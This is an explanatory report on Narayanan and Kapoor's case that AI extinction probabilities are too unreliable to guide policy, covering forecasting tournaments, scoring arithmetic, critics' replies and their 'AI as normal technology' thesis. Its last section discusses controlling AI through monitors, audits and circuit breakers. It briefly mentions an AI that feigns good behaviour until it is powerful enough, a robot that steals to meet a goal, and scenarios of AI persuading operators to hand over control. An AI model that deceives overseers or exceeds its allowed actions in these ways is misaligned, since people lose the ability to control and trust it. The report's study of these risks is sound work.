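# Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case against AI extinction probabilities

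## The authors, their work and the numbers they dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University who study what artificial intelligence can and cannot do, and what happens when institutions rely on it. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify a numerical probability of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it. A year later, they explained at length why they expect AI's effects to come gradually and people to stay in control.

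Readers tend to conflate three claims: that the published numbers are unreliable, that the risk is low, and that governments should not restrict AI development. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the first claim. They also assert the third and promise to defend it elsewhere. They are less committed to the second, since they think even the lower estimates may be vast overestimates but add that nobody can know for sure. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the other two. Ajeya Cotra comes close to doing so in *Science and speculation* (2026). Cotra worries a good deal about extinction and was more sympathetic to the essay than most people with that worry, but strongly disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger itself.

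The dispute reached the general public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the posts for the news site Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. They thought it reckless not to take the warnings seriously, but conceded that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's figure was about future systems, and Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic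 Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered current risks low.

Several commentators criticized Hubinger's number. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at it. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, answered Hubinger by quoting the 2024 essay's remark that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's. (Shendruk wrongly gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030; he had said within a decade.) In October the economics columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, pointed out that the usual way to test a forecaster, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, is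 of little use when the forecast is human extinction.

### What the numbers refer to

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, but "doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner (2026) explains in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

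Most of the scenarios behind high estimates involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define it slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, and expect humanity to die out if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the concept of superintelligence is coherent.

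Public estimates span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Among those Scribner collected, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%, Elon Musk gave around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10% to 25%. Amodei's estimate was for a "catastrophic outcome", which does not necessarily mean extinction. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI, declined to give a figure and said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

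Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has given different estimates of the risk from AI. Bensinger and colleagues quote him calling a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, and also saying, in April 2024, that he actually put the existential threat above 50%. By August 2026 he was saying 10% to 20%. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

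### From predicting people to predicting extinction

Before they wrote about AI extinction probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor studied software that predicts what a particular person will do. Courts, employers and welfare agencies buy such software to predict, for instance, whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), written with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, they examined eight applications, including pretrial risk scoring with tools like COMPAS, which American courts have used to rate defendants. The same objections applied to all eight. Some were technical. Data about one population can mislead when an agency applies it to another, and people's lives may be hard to predict however much data one collects. Other objections were about legitimacy, since people whom the software marks as risks often have no way to contest the result.

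Narayanan and Kapoor raise both kinds of objection again in the extinction essay, which is closer to their earlier work than it might look. They say that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also thank the students of a Princeton course on the limits to prediction.

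Their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, began in 2022, and a book of the same name followed in September 2024. They used "snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. For general readers, the book was most useful for distinguishing predictive AI, which scores defendants and job applicants, from generative AI, which writes text and makes images. They were much harsher about predictive AI. They also gave a chapter to whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, which was a little odd in a book mostly about present-day products.

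The extinction essay had appeared in the newsletter that July. In it, they extended their doubts about forecasting individual lives to forecasting human extinction, arguing only that no known method supports the probabilities in circulation. They meant the essay to be the first in a series for policymakers, and did not say in it what they expected from AI.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects depend on people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this view with the tendency of both optimists and pessimists to treat AI as something like a separate species. The response surprised them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done. In September 2025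 they renamed their newsletter after it and shifted the newsletter's focus from AI's present and near-term effects to the medium term. They are expanding the essay into a second book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

On 10 November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). According to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), it will measure AI's progress and its effects on society, study what holds those effects back, and work on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover.

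The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. This is a change of emphasis from the 2025 guide, where they explained that they hardly discussed the idea because their disagreement with others was not about it. They argued that even a self-improving AI would run into obstacles outside itself. They still hold that view, but they now want early warning, and they concede that many forecasts of explosive progress depend on this loop.

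### How forecasters arrive at a figure

The simplest way to produce an extinction estimate is to state one, as Hubinger did. Another way is to survey people who work in the field. The best-known survey, by AI Impacts, asked thousands of AI researchers about the technology's future. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the complaint that the researchers who replied may differ from those who did not. Shendruk quotes a warning in the survey's own report that such experts do not seem to forecast accurately across the range of questions they were asked.

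Surveys also differ in the outcomes they cover. Scribner reproduced results from a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That figure is not directly comparable to Hubinger's 10%, because catastrophic harm need not mean extinction.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a much more careful exercise, and Narayanan and Kapoor considered it the best anyone had run. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts, brought together 169 people. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists them as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of political and economic events. The term comes from the work of the psychologist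 Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers. The experts knew about particular threats, including AI, nuclear war and disease.

Over four months, the participants made forecasts and debated them in four stages. They submitted written reasons with their probabilities, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Since the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they scored the long-range questions by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. The hope is that people who try hard to find the right answer will expect other serious forecasters to come close to it too.

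Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less, and a quarter gave answers that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell from zero on the graph. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' median. The spread among the experts is far wider, with the top of their middle half 48 times the bottom, even though they had read each other's arguments for months.

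*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the tournament's report, described "large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence of beliefs". Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In a later study, the organisers traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models in the written reasons for the numbers, at least for the part that matters most, which is how likely things are to go badly once powerful AI exists. They found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or it might look for resources in space and people would be fine.

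Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures should not be quoted as what experts think now. The Institute has since checked some of the shorter-range answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. This result also weakens an argument by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that experts in a subject forecast worse.

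Tetlock has moved on to a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The project also covers much smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths. This seems to be its most useful feature, because people can see whether those disasters happen.

### "AI skeptics"

Shendruk and Ball both use the weakness of the numbers to argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing today. Narayanan and Kapoor are easily mistaken for general sceptics about AI, because critics of the industry quote them to make this argument and because their first book was titled *AI Snake Oil*.

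Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label of AI sceptics. In the 2025 guide they tell readers not to let the title of *AI as Normal Technology* "fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics", and say that the view could seem sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. Their expectations about jobs are towards the more aggressive end of what economists predict. They accept that academics may make extinction forecasts and companies may consult them, but they object to governments using them.

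In the STABL announcement, Kapoor and colleagues chart views on AI by how seriously a person takes its power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow that transformation. They put themselves high on both axes. In their chart, people who want to shield existing institutions from AI take the bottlenecks seriously but not the technology. They place many chief executives of AI companies high on the technology and low on the bottlenecks, because these executives expect superintelligence to sweep the bottlenecks away. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same corner, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing the growth of AI's capabilities.

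## Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue by elimination. They go through the ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction and reject each one. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. A government should act on a probability only if the forecaster can justify it to a sceptic.
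2. A forecaster can do this by counting similar past events (induction), by working the figure out from a trusted model (deduction), or by relying on personal judgement and pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. There is no other known way.
3. No past events are similar enough to human extinction by AI.
4. Nobody has a trustworthy model of how technology and politics will develop.
5. Accuracy on other questions does not show that a forecaster is accurate on this one.

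The premise about governments is a political principle. The other premises are about forecasting, and Narayanan and Kapoor defend them with examples and some arithmetic.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, in principle, an event that can happen only once can be given a probability, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of the practice. "Our argument is empirical," they write, and they accept that extinction forecasts could in theory become reliable. To answer them, a critic therefore has to show that someone has good grounds for a particular figure, not just that unique events can have probabilities.

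### Past events and models

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past events a reference class. There is never one correct class, since the insurer could look at drivers in the same city, of the same age or with the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the choice might change the estimate by 20%, a difference an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

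Extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. They admit the difference is one of degree, but do not say how close a reference class has to be.

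Induction can fail even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, a regular curve on which deadlier attacks are rarer. titotal extended the curve to an attack that kills everyone and got a chance of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, then explained why nobody should take the figure seriously. The trend held over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation assumes it holds for seven more. If the trend bent down very slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times lower. Counting deaths from AI would be even less useful, because there are few of them and they involve today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

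Asteroid impacts are the exception. Scientists use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, then extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and cause agriculture to collapse. The frequency of impacts at that energy gives the risk. This is also an extrapolation, but there is better reason to expect the pattern to hold because the process is purely physical. Even so, titotal notes that the model leaves out what people would do. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that humanity would deflect the asteroid.

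With AI, nearly all the uncertainty is about what people will invent and how they will govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those in the asteroid model, and they add that such work does not address loss of control. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the need to allow for the chance that even a good model is wrong. For very unlikely disasters, this allowance often matters more than anything the model calculates. A model cannot be used to calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so the forecaster has to guess.

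### Judgement and track records

That leaves subjective probability, which comes from a forecaster's judgement rather than from data or a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters' track records are invaluable in geopolitics. But if someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, they argue that the record would give us no reason to believe it, because the two subjects have so little in common.

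Some forecasters have similar doubts. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that habits which help with short-term questions, such as expecting things to change slowly, may hurt with long-term ones. Sempere quotes Tetlock's view from 2015 that there was no evidence of anyone forecasting politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. Sempere also cites a later result in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead with fairly good scores. But slow-moving variables are probably among the easier things to forecast, and the arrival of superintelligence would not be a slow-moving variable.

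The 2022 tournament scored participants against one another's forecasts. This method works only if extra effort brings participants closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort helps much when there is so little evidence to find. They also point out that future participants can now use the tournament's published medians as an easy guess. Later forecasts could converge on those medians without anyone having learned anything.

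### Would a track record expose an inflated risk?

Extinction is also a tail risk, a very improbable and very harmful event. Suppose one forecaster puts its probability at 1% and another at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records could not show who is right, even if the reference class problem were solved.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each forecast a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, but G never reports less than a floor, e, of 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take to tell that from their scores?

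A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

F and G differ only on events whose true probability p is below e. On such an event, F's expected advantage is:

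- Logarithmic score: p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))
- Brier score: (e − p)²

F's average advantage over all events is about e²/4 for the logarithmic score and e³/3 for the Brier score. With e at 1%, that is 0.000025 and 0.00000033 per event. Luck has a far larger effect, giving each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N events varies by about √(0.1/N). This variation shrinks to the size of F's advantage only when N is around 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 10¹² for the Brier score. Being 95% sure that F comes out ahead would take several times as many events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

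That conclusion depends on F and G forecasting different events. In a tournament, forecasters usually answer the same questions. The following calculation is original to this report. If F and G forecast the same events, they get identical scores on every event whose true probability is 1% or more, so luck on those events doesn't affect the comparison. The variance of the difference between their logarithmic scores is then only about e²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better, N must be about 10.8/e², or 108,000, under the logarithmic score, and about 81,000 under the Brier score. Only 1 in 100 of those events has a true probability below 1%, so an evaluator who compares only these events needs roughly 1,000 of them under the logarithmic score. G's forecasts imply that ten of those 1,000 events will happen, but only about five will.

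Larger exaggerations can be detected after fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduces ways to check whether forecasts of extreme events are reliable, and argues that the usual scores are not enough for this. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a point about the usual scores, but evaluators can detect overestimated tail risks when there are many comparable events. Forecasts of extinction by AI are impossible to check because they have no such reference class, and the arithmetic about F and G adds little to that argument.

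### Are the estimates too high?

Bias can persist in a forecast that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect an upward bias. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can reasonably fear it will change the world for the worse. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many effective altruists worry about extinction. People with such worries may be more inclined to take up forecasting. These reasons are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure how much they affect the estimates.

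Their argument from scoring is weaker. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. They infer that someone with only a rough range in mind should report the higher end of it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The median is 0.1%, but reporting the mean, about 3.4%, gives the best expected logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a true belief. But by the ordinary rules of probability, this person's probability of the disaster is about 3.4%, so it is hard to call that figure inflated.

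No one would be left to impose the infinite penalty after extinction, either. Sempere describes an incentive in the opposite direction. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it takes 50 years on average to happen. Until it does, people who said roughly 0% have better records than people who said 2%. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) similarly argues that current scores do too little to penalise forecasters who ignore tail risks.

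In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility that the estimates are biased downward. They say that they find the reasons for downward bias less persuasive, and that it is out of scope because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. The second reason concerns the burden of proof and does not help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

titotal finds biases in both directions. People who have seen films about killer AI may overestimate the danger because examples come easily to mind, while people who expect the future to resemble the present may underestimate it. There is also a false kind of humility. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, thinking it arrogant to go lower. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

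The wording of the question can matter even more. titotal quotes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of the two answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude, though practised forecasters might be more consistent than these members of the public.

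Breaking the problem into steps does not reliably help. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six hurdles and a 50% chance of clearing each. He probably ignored that a candidate who clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next. Estimates of AI risk often have the same structure, and errors at each step multiply into a large error in the final estimate. titotal concludes that these estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

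### The case for giving a number anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended such forecasts in a reply to the essay. Hickman mainly argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Words like "likely" mean different things to different people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that numbers do too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they thought was about a thousand times too high for that label.

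Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast are informative even when its level is doubtful. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand, while the second, who had given it an 80% chance, barely changes theirs. The difference in how much they update shows where they disagree.

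The first person's numbers are inconsistent. Anyone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put extinction at one in a thousand if it happened, must already give extinction a chance of at least one in 100,000. This helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the example had used words instead of numbers. But someone's probabilities can be consistent and still have nothing to do with the world.

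Hickman cites Ukraine as evidence that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% by 15 December, 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast did well, but the question was about war between states and had an answer within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that kind.

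Nuclear war is the harder case for them. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so there is very little data. Hickman quotes the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compared estimating the risk to forecasting a present-day American election using only the elections before 1804. Acton still thinks it is worth trying, partly because people learn from asking what would raise or lower the risk. A policymaker can benefit from that exercise without believing the final figure. But if that is the main benefit, the forecasters' reasoning is more useful than a headline p(doom).

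### Superforecasters against AI experts

Hickman's last suggestion is to put more trust in people who have been right about AI in the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that a good record of forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores is evidence of skill at forecasting more of them. On extinction, though, they preferred the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts'. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also prefers superforecasters' estimates to experts' on biological catastrophes, but describes the evidence on track records as scant.

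On AI progress, the superforecasters have done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
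| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. That doesn't prove the experts understood AI better. The experts were further off on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected faster change in their own fields, and AI happened to be the field where change was fast.

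Later forecasts have gone wrong in the same direction. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Most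 forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail on it. As late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. This evidence, from questions far more ordinary than extinction, supports Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. It also undermines their preference for superforecasters, which depends on skill carrying over.

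Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work is now 2047, and the experts' is 2050.

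All these results are about how fast AI progresses and how much it matters. Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think extinction very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore little reason to prefer their median estimate of extinction risk, 3%, to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

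## Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction probabilities don't depend on how fast AI changes the world, but *AI as Normal Technology* does present their view of the future. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI as a tool, to predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and to recommend that people treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect its economic and social effects to take decades, and argue that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

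Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They don't expect AI's capabilities to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it is about what happens after a capability exists. They accept that many readers find the core of the thesis almost tautological. A claim that weak is hard to refute, but they also made some specific predictions that could turn out wrong.

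### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, including the changes in work, organisation and law that its use requires. Benefits and harms both come from use, so the slow later stages limit how fast either can occur.

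Software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can slow each stage. Invention depends on researchers finding better ways to learn from data, and Narayanan and Kapoor think crowding around popular ideas slows that search. The methods behind sepsis prediction already existed, but turning them into a reliable product was hard. Epic's tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the developers had in effect given it part of the answer.

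Adoption brings other delays. To adopt an AI tool, a hospital's medical director has to meet with everyone affected, pay the supplier, hire people to connect the tool to existing systems and send doctors for training. For such tools to spread through medicine, hospitals would also have to reorganise work around them while complying with malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation. Such changes can take decades. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

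The AI Futures Project, whose members include Scott Alexander, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will set the pace. A hospital must approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

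Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much the result depends on what a survey counts as use, and neither figure measures whether patients did better. All these numbers are also old, given how quickly AI changes.

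Averages don't fully answer the objection, because the AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so they could change quickly while hospitals stayed much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for a thesis about whether people can stay in control.

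The two sides also disagree about how fast an AI can learn a practical skill. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of similar practice and improvement, because their developers could not safely let them make mistakes on the road. The critics point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only reflect how much data today's AI needs. That is a fair point about learning, but even if a car learned to drive in a week, its developers would still have to persuade regulators and passengers that it was safe.

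### Intelligence and power

Arguments about superintelligence often place animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think no such scale exists and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They prefer to consider power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. In that sense they are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. AI is another such tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor would compare an AI with people using AI, not with people working without it.

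In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They do not say which definition leads to which verdict, but their argument suggests that superintelligence is incoherent if it means a position far up a single scale, because no such scale exists, and impossible if it means doing nearly everything better than people who have AI tools. Machines win at chess because fast calculation decides the game, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

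In many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the unavoidable mistakes "irreducible error", and think people are already close to this limit in two areas that feature heavily in hopes and fears about AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

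The AI Futures Project answers the complaint about definitions with a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define. It is unclear whether a person is larger than a snake that is longer but much thinner, but a jumbo jet is still larger than both.

The critics agree that some forecasting error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should be at current human performance. Someone might have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980 and at individual superforecasters in 2010. Evolution also did not select people for their scores in forecasting contests. In a footnote, however, the critics concede that the limit might be exactly where people are now.

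Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they never said biology set the limit. AI, like better polling, training and software, improves what a human team can do. This answers the point about evolution but creates a new problem. If the human team may use any AI it likes, an AI working alone could beat it only when the humans got in the way. The prediction can fail only in its original form, where the team has simple tools.

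Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If many important jobs go the same way, people who use AI will nominally have great power but little to contribute. Replacing the word "intelligence" with "power" does not settle whether that will happen, because it depends on the jobs.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear as a sequence in which AI becomes more capable, then more powerful, then uncontrollable. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining enough power to escape control.

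Narayanan and Kapoor favour controls that do not require a person to approve every action, because that person would end up rubber-stamping decisions or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, and monitors can watch for behaviour outside the expected range. Engineers can restrict a system to the data and tools its task requires, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want most of these controls anyway, since poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. They also expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

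Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well in less important ones. For example, if someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. They wrote in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

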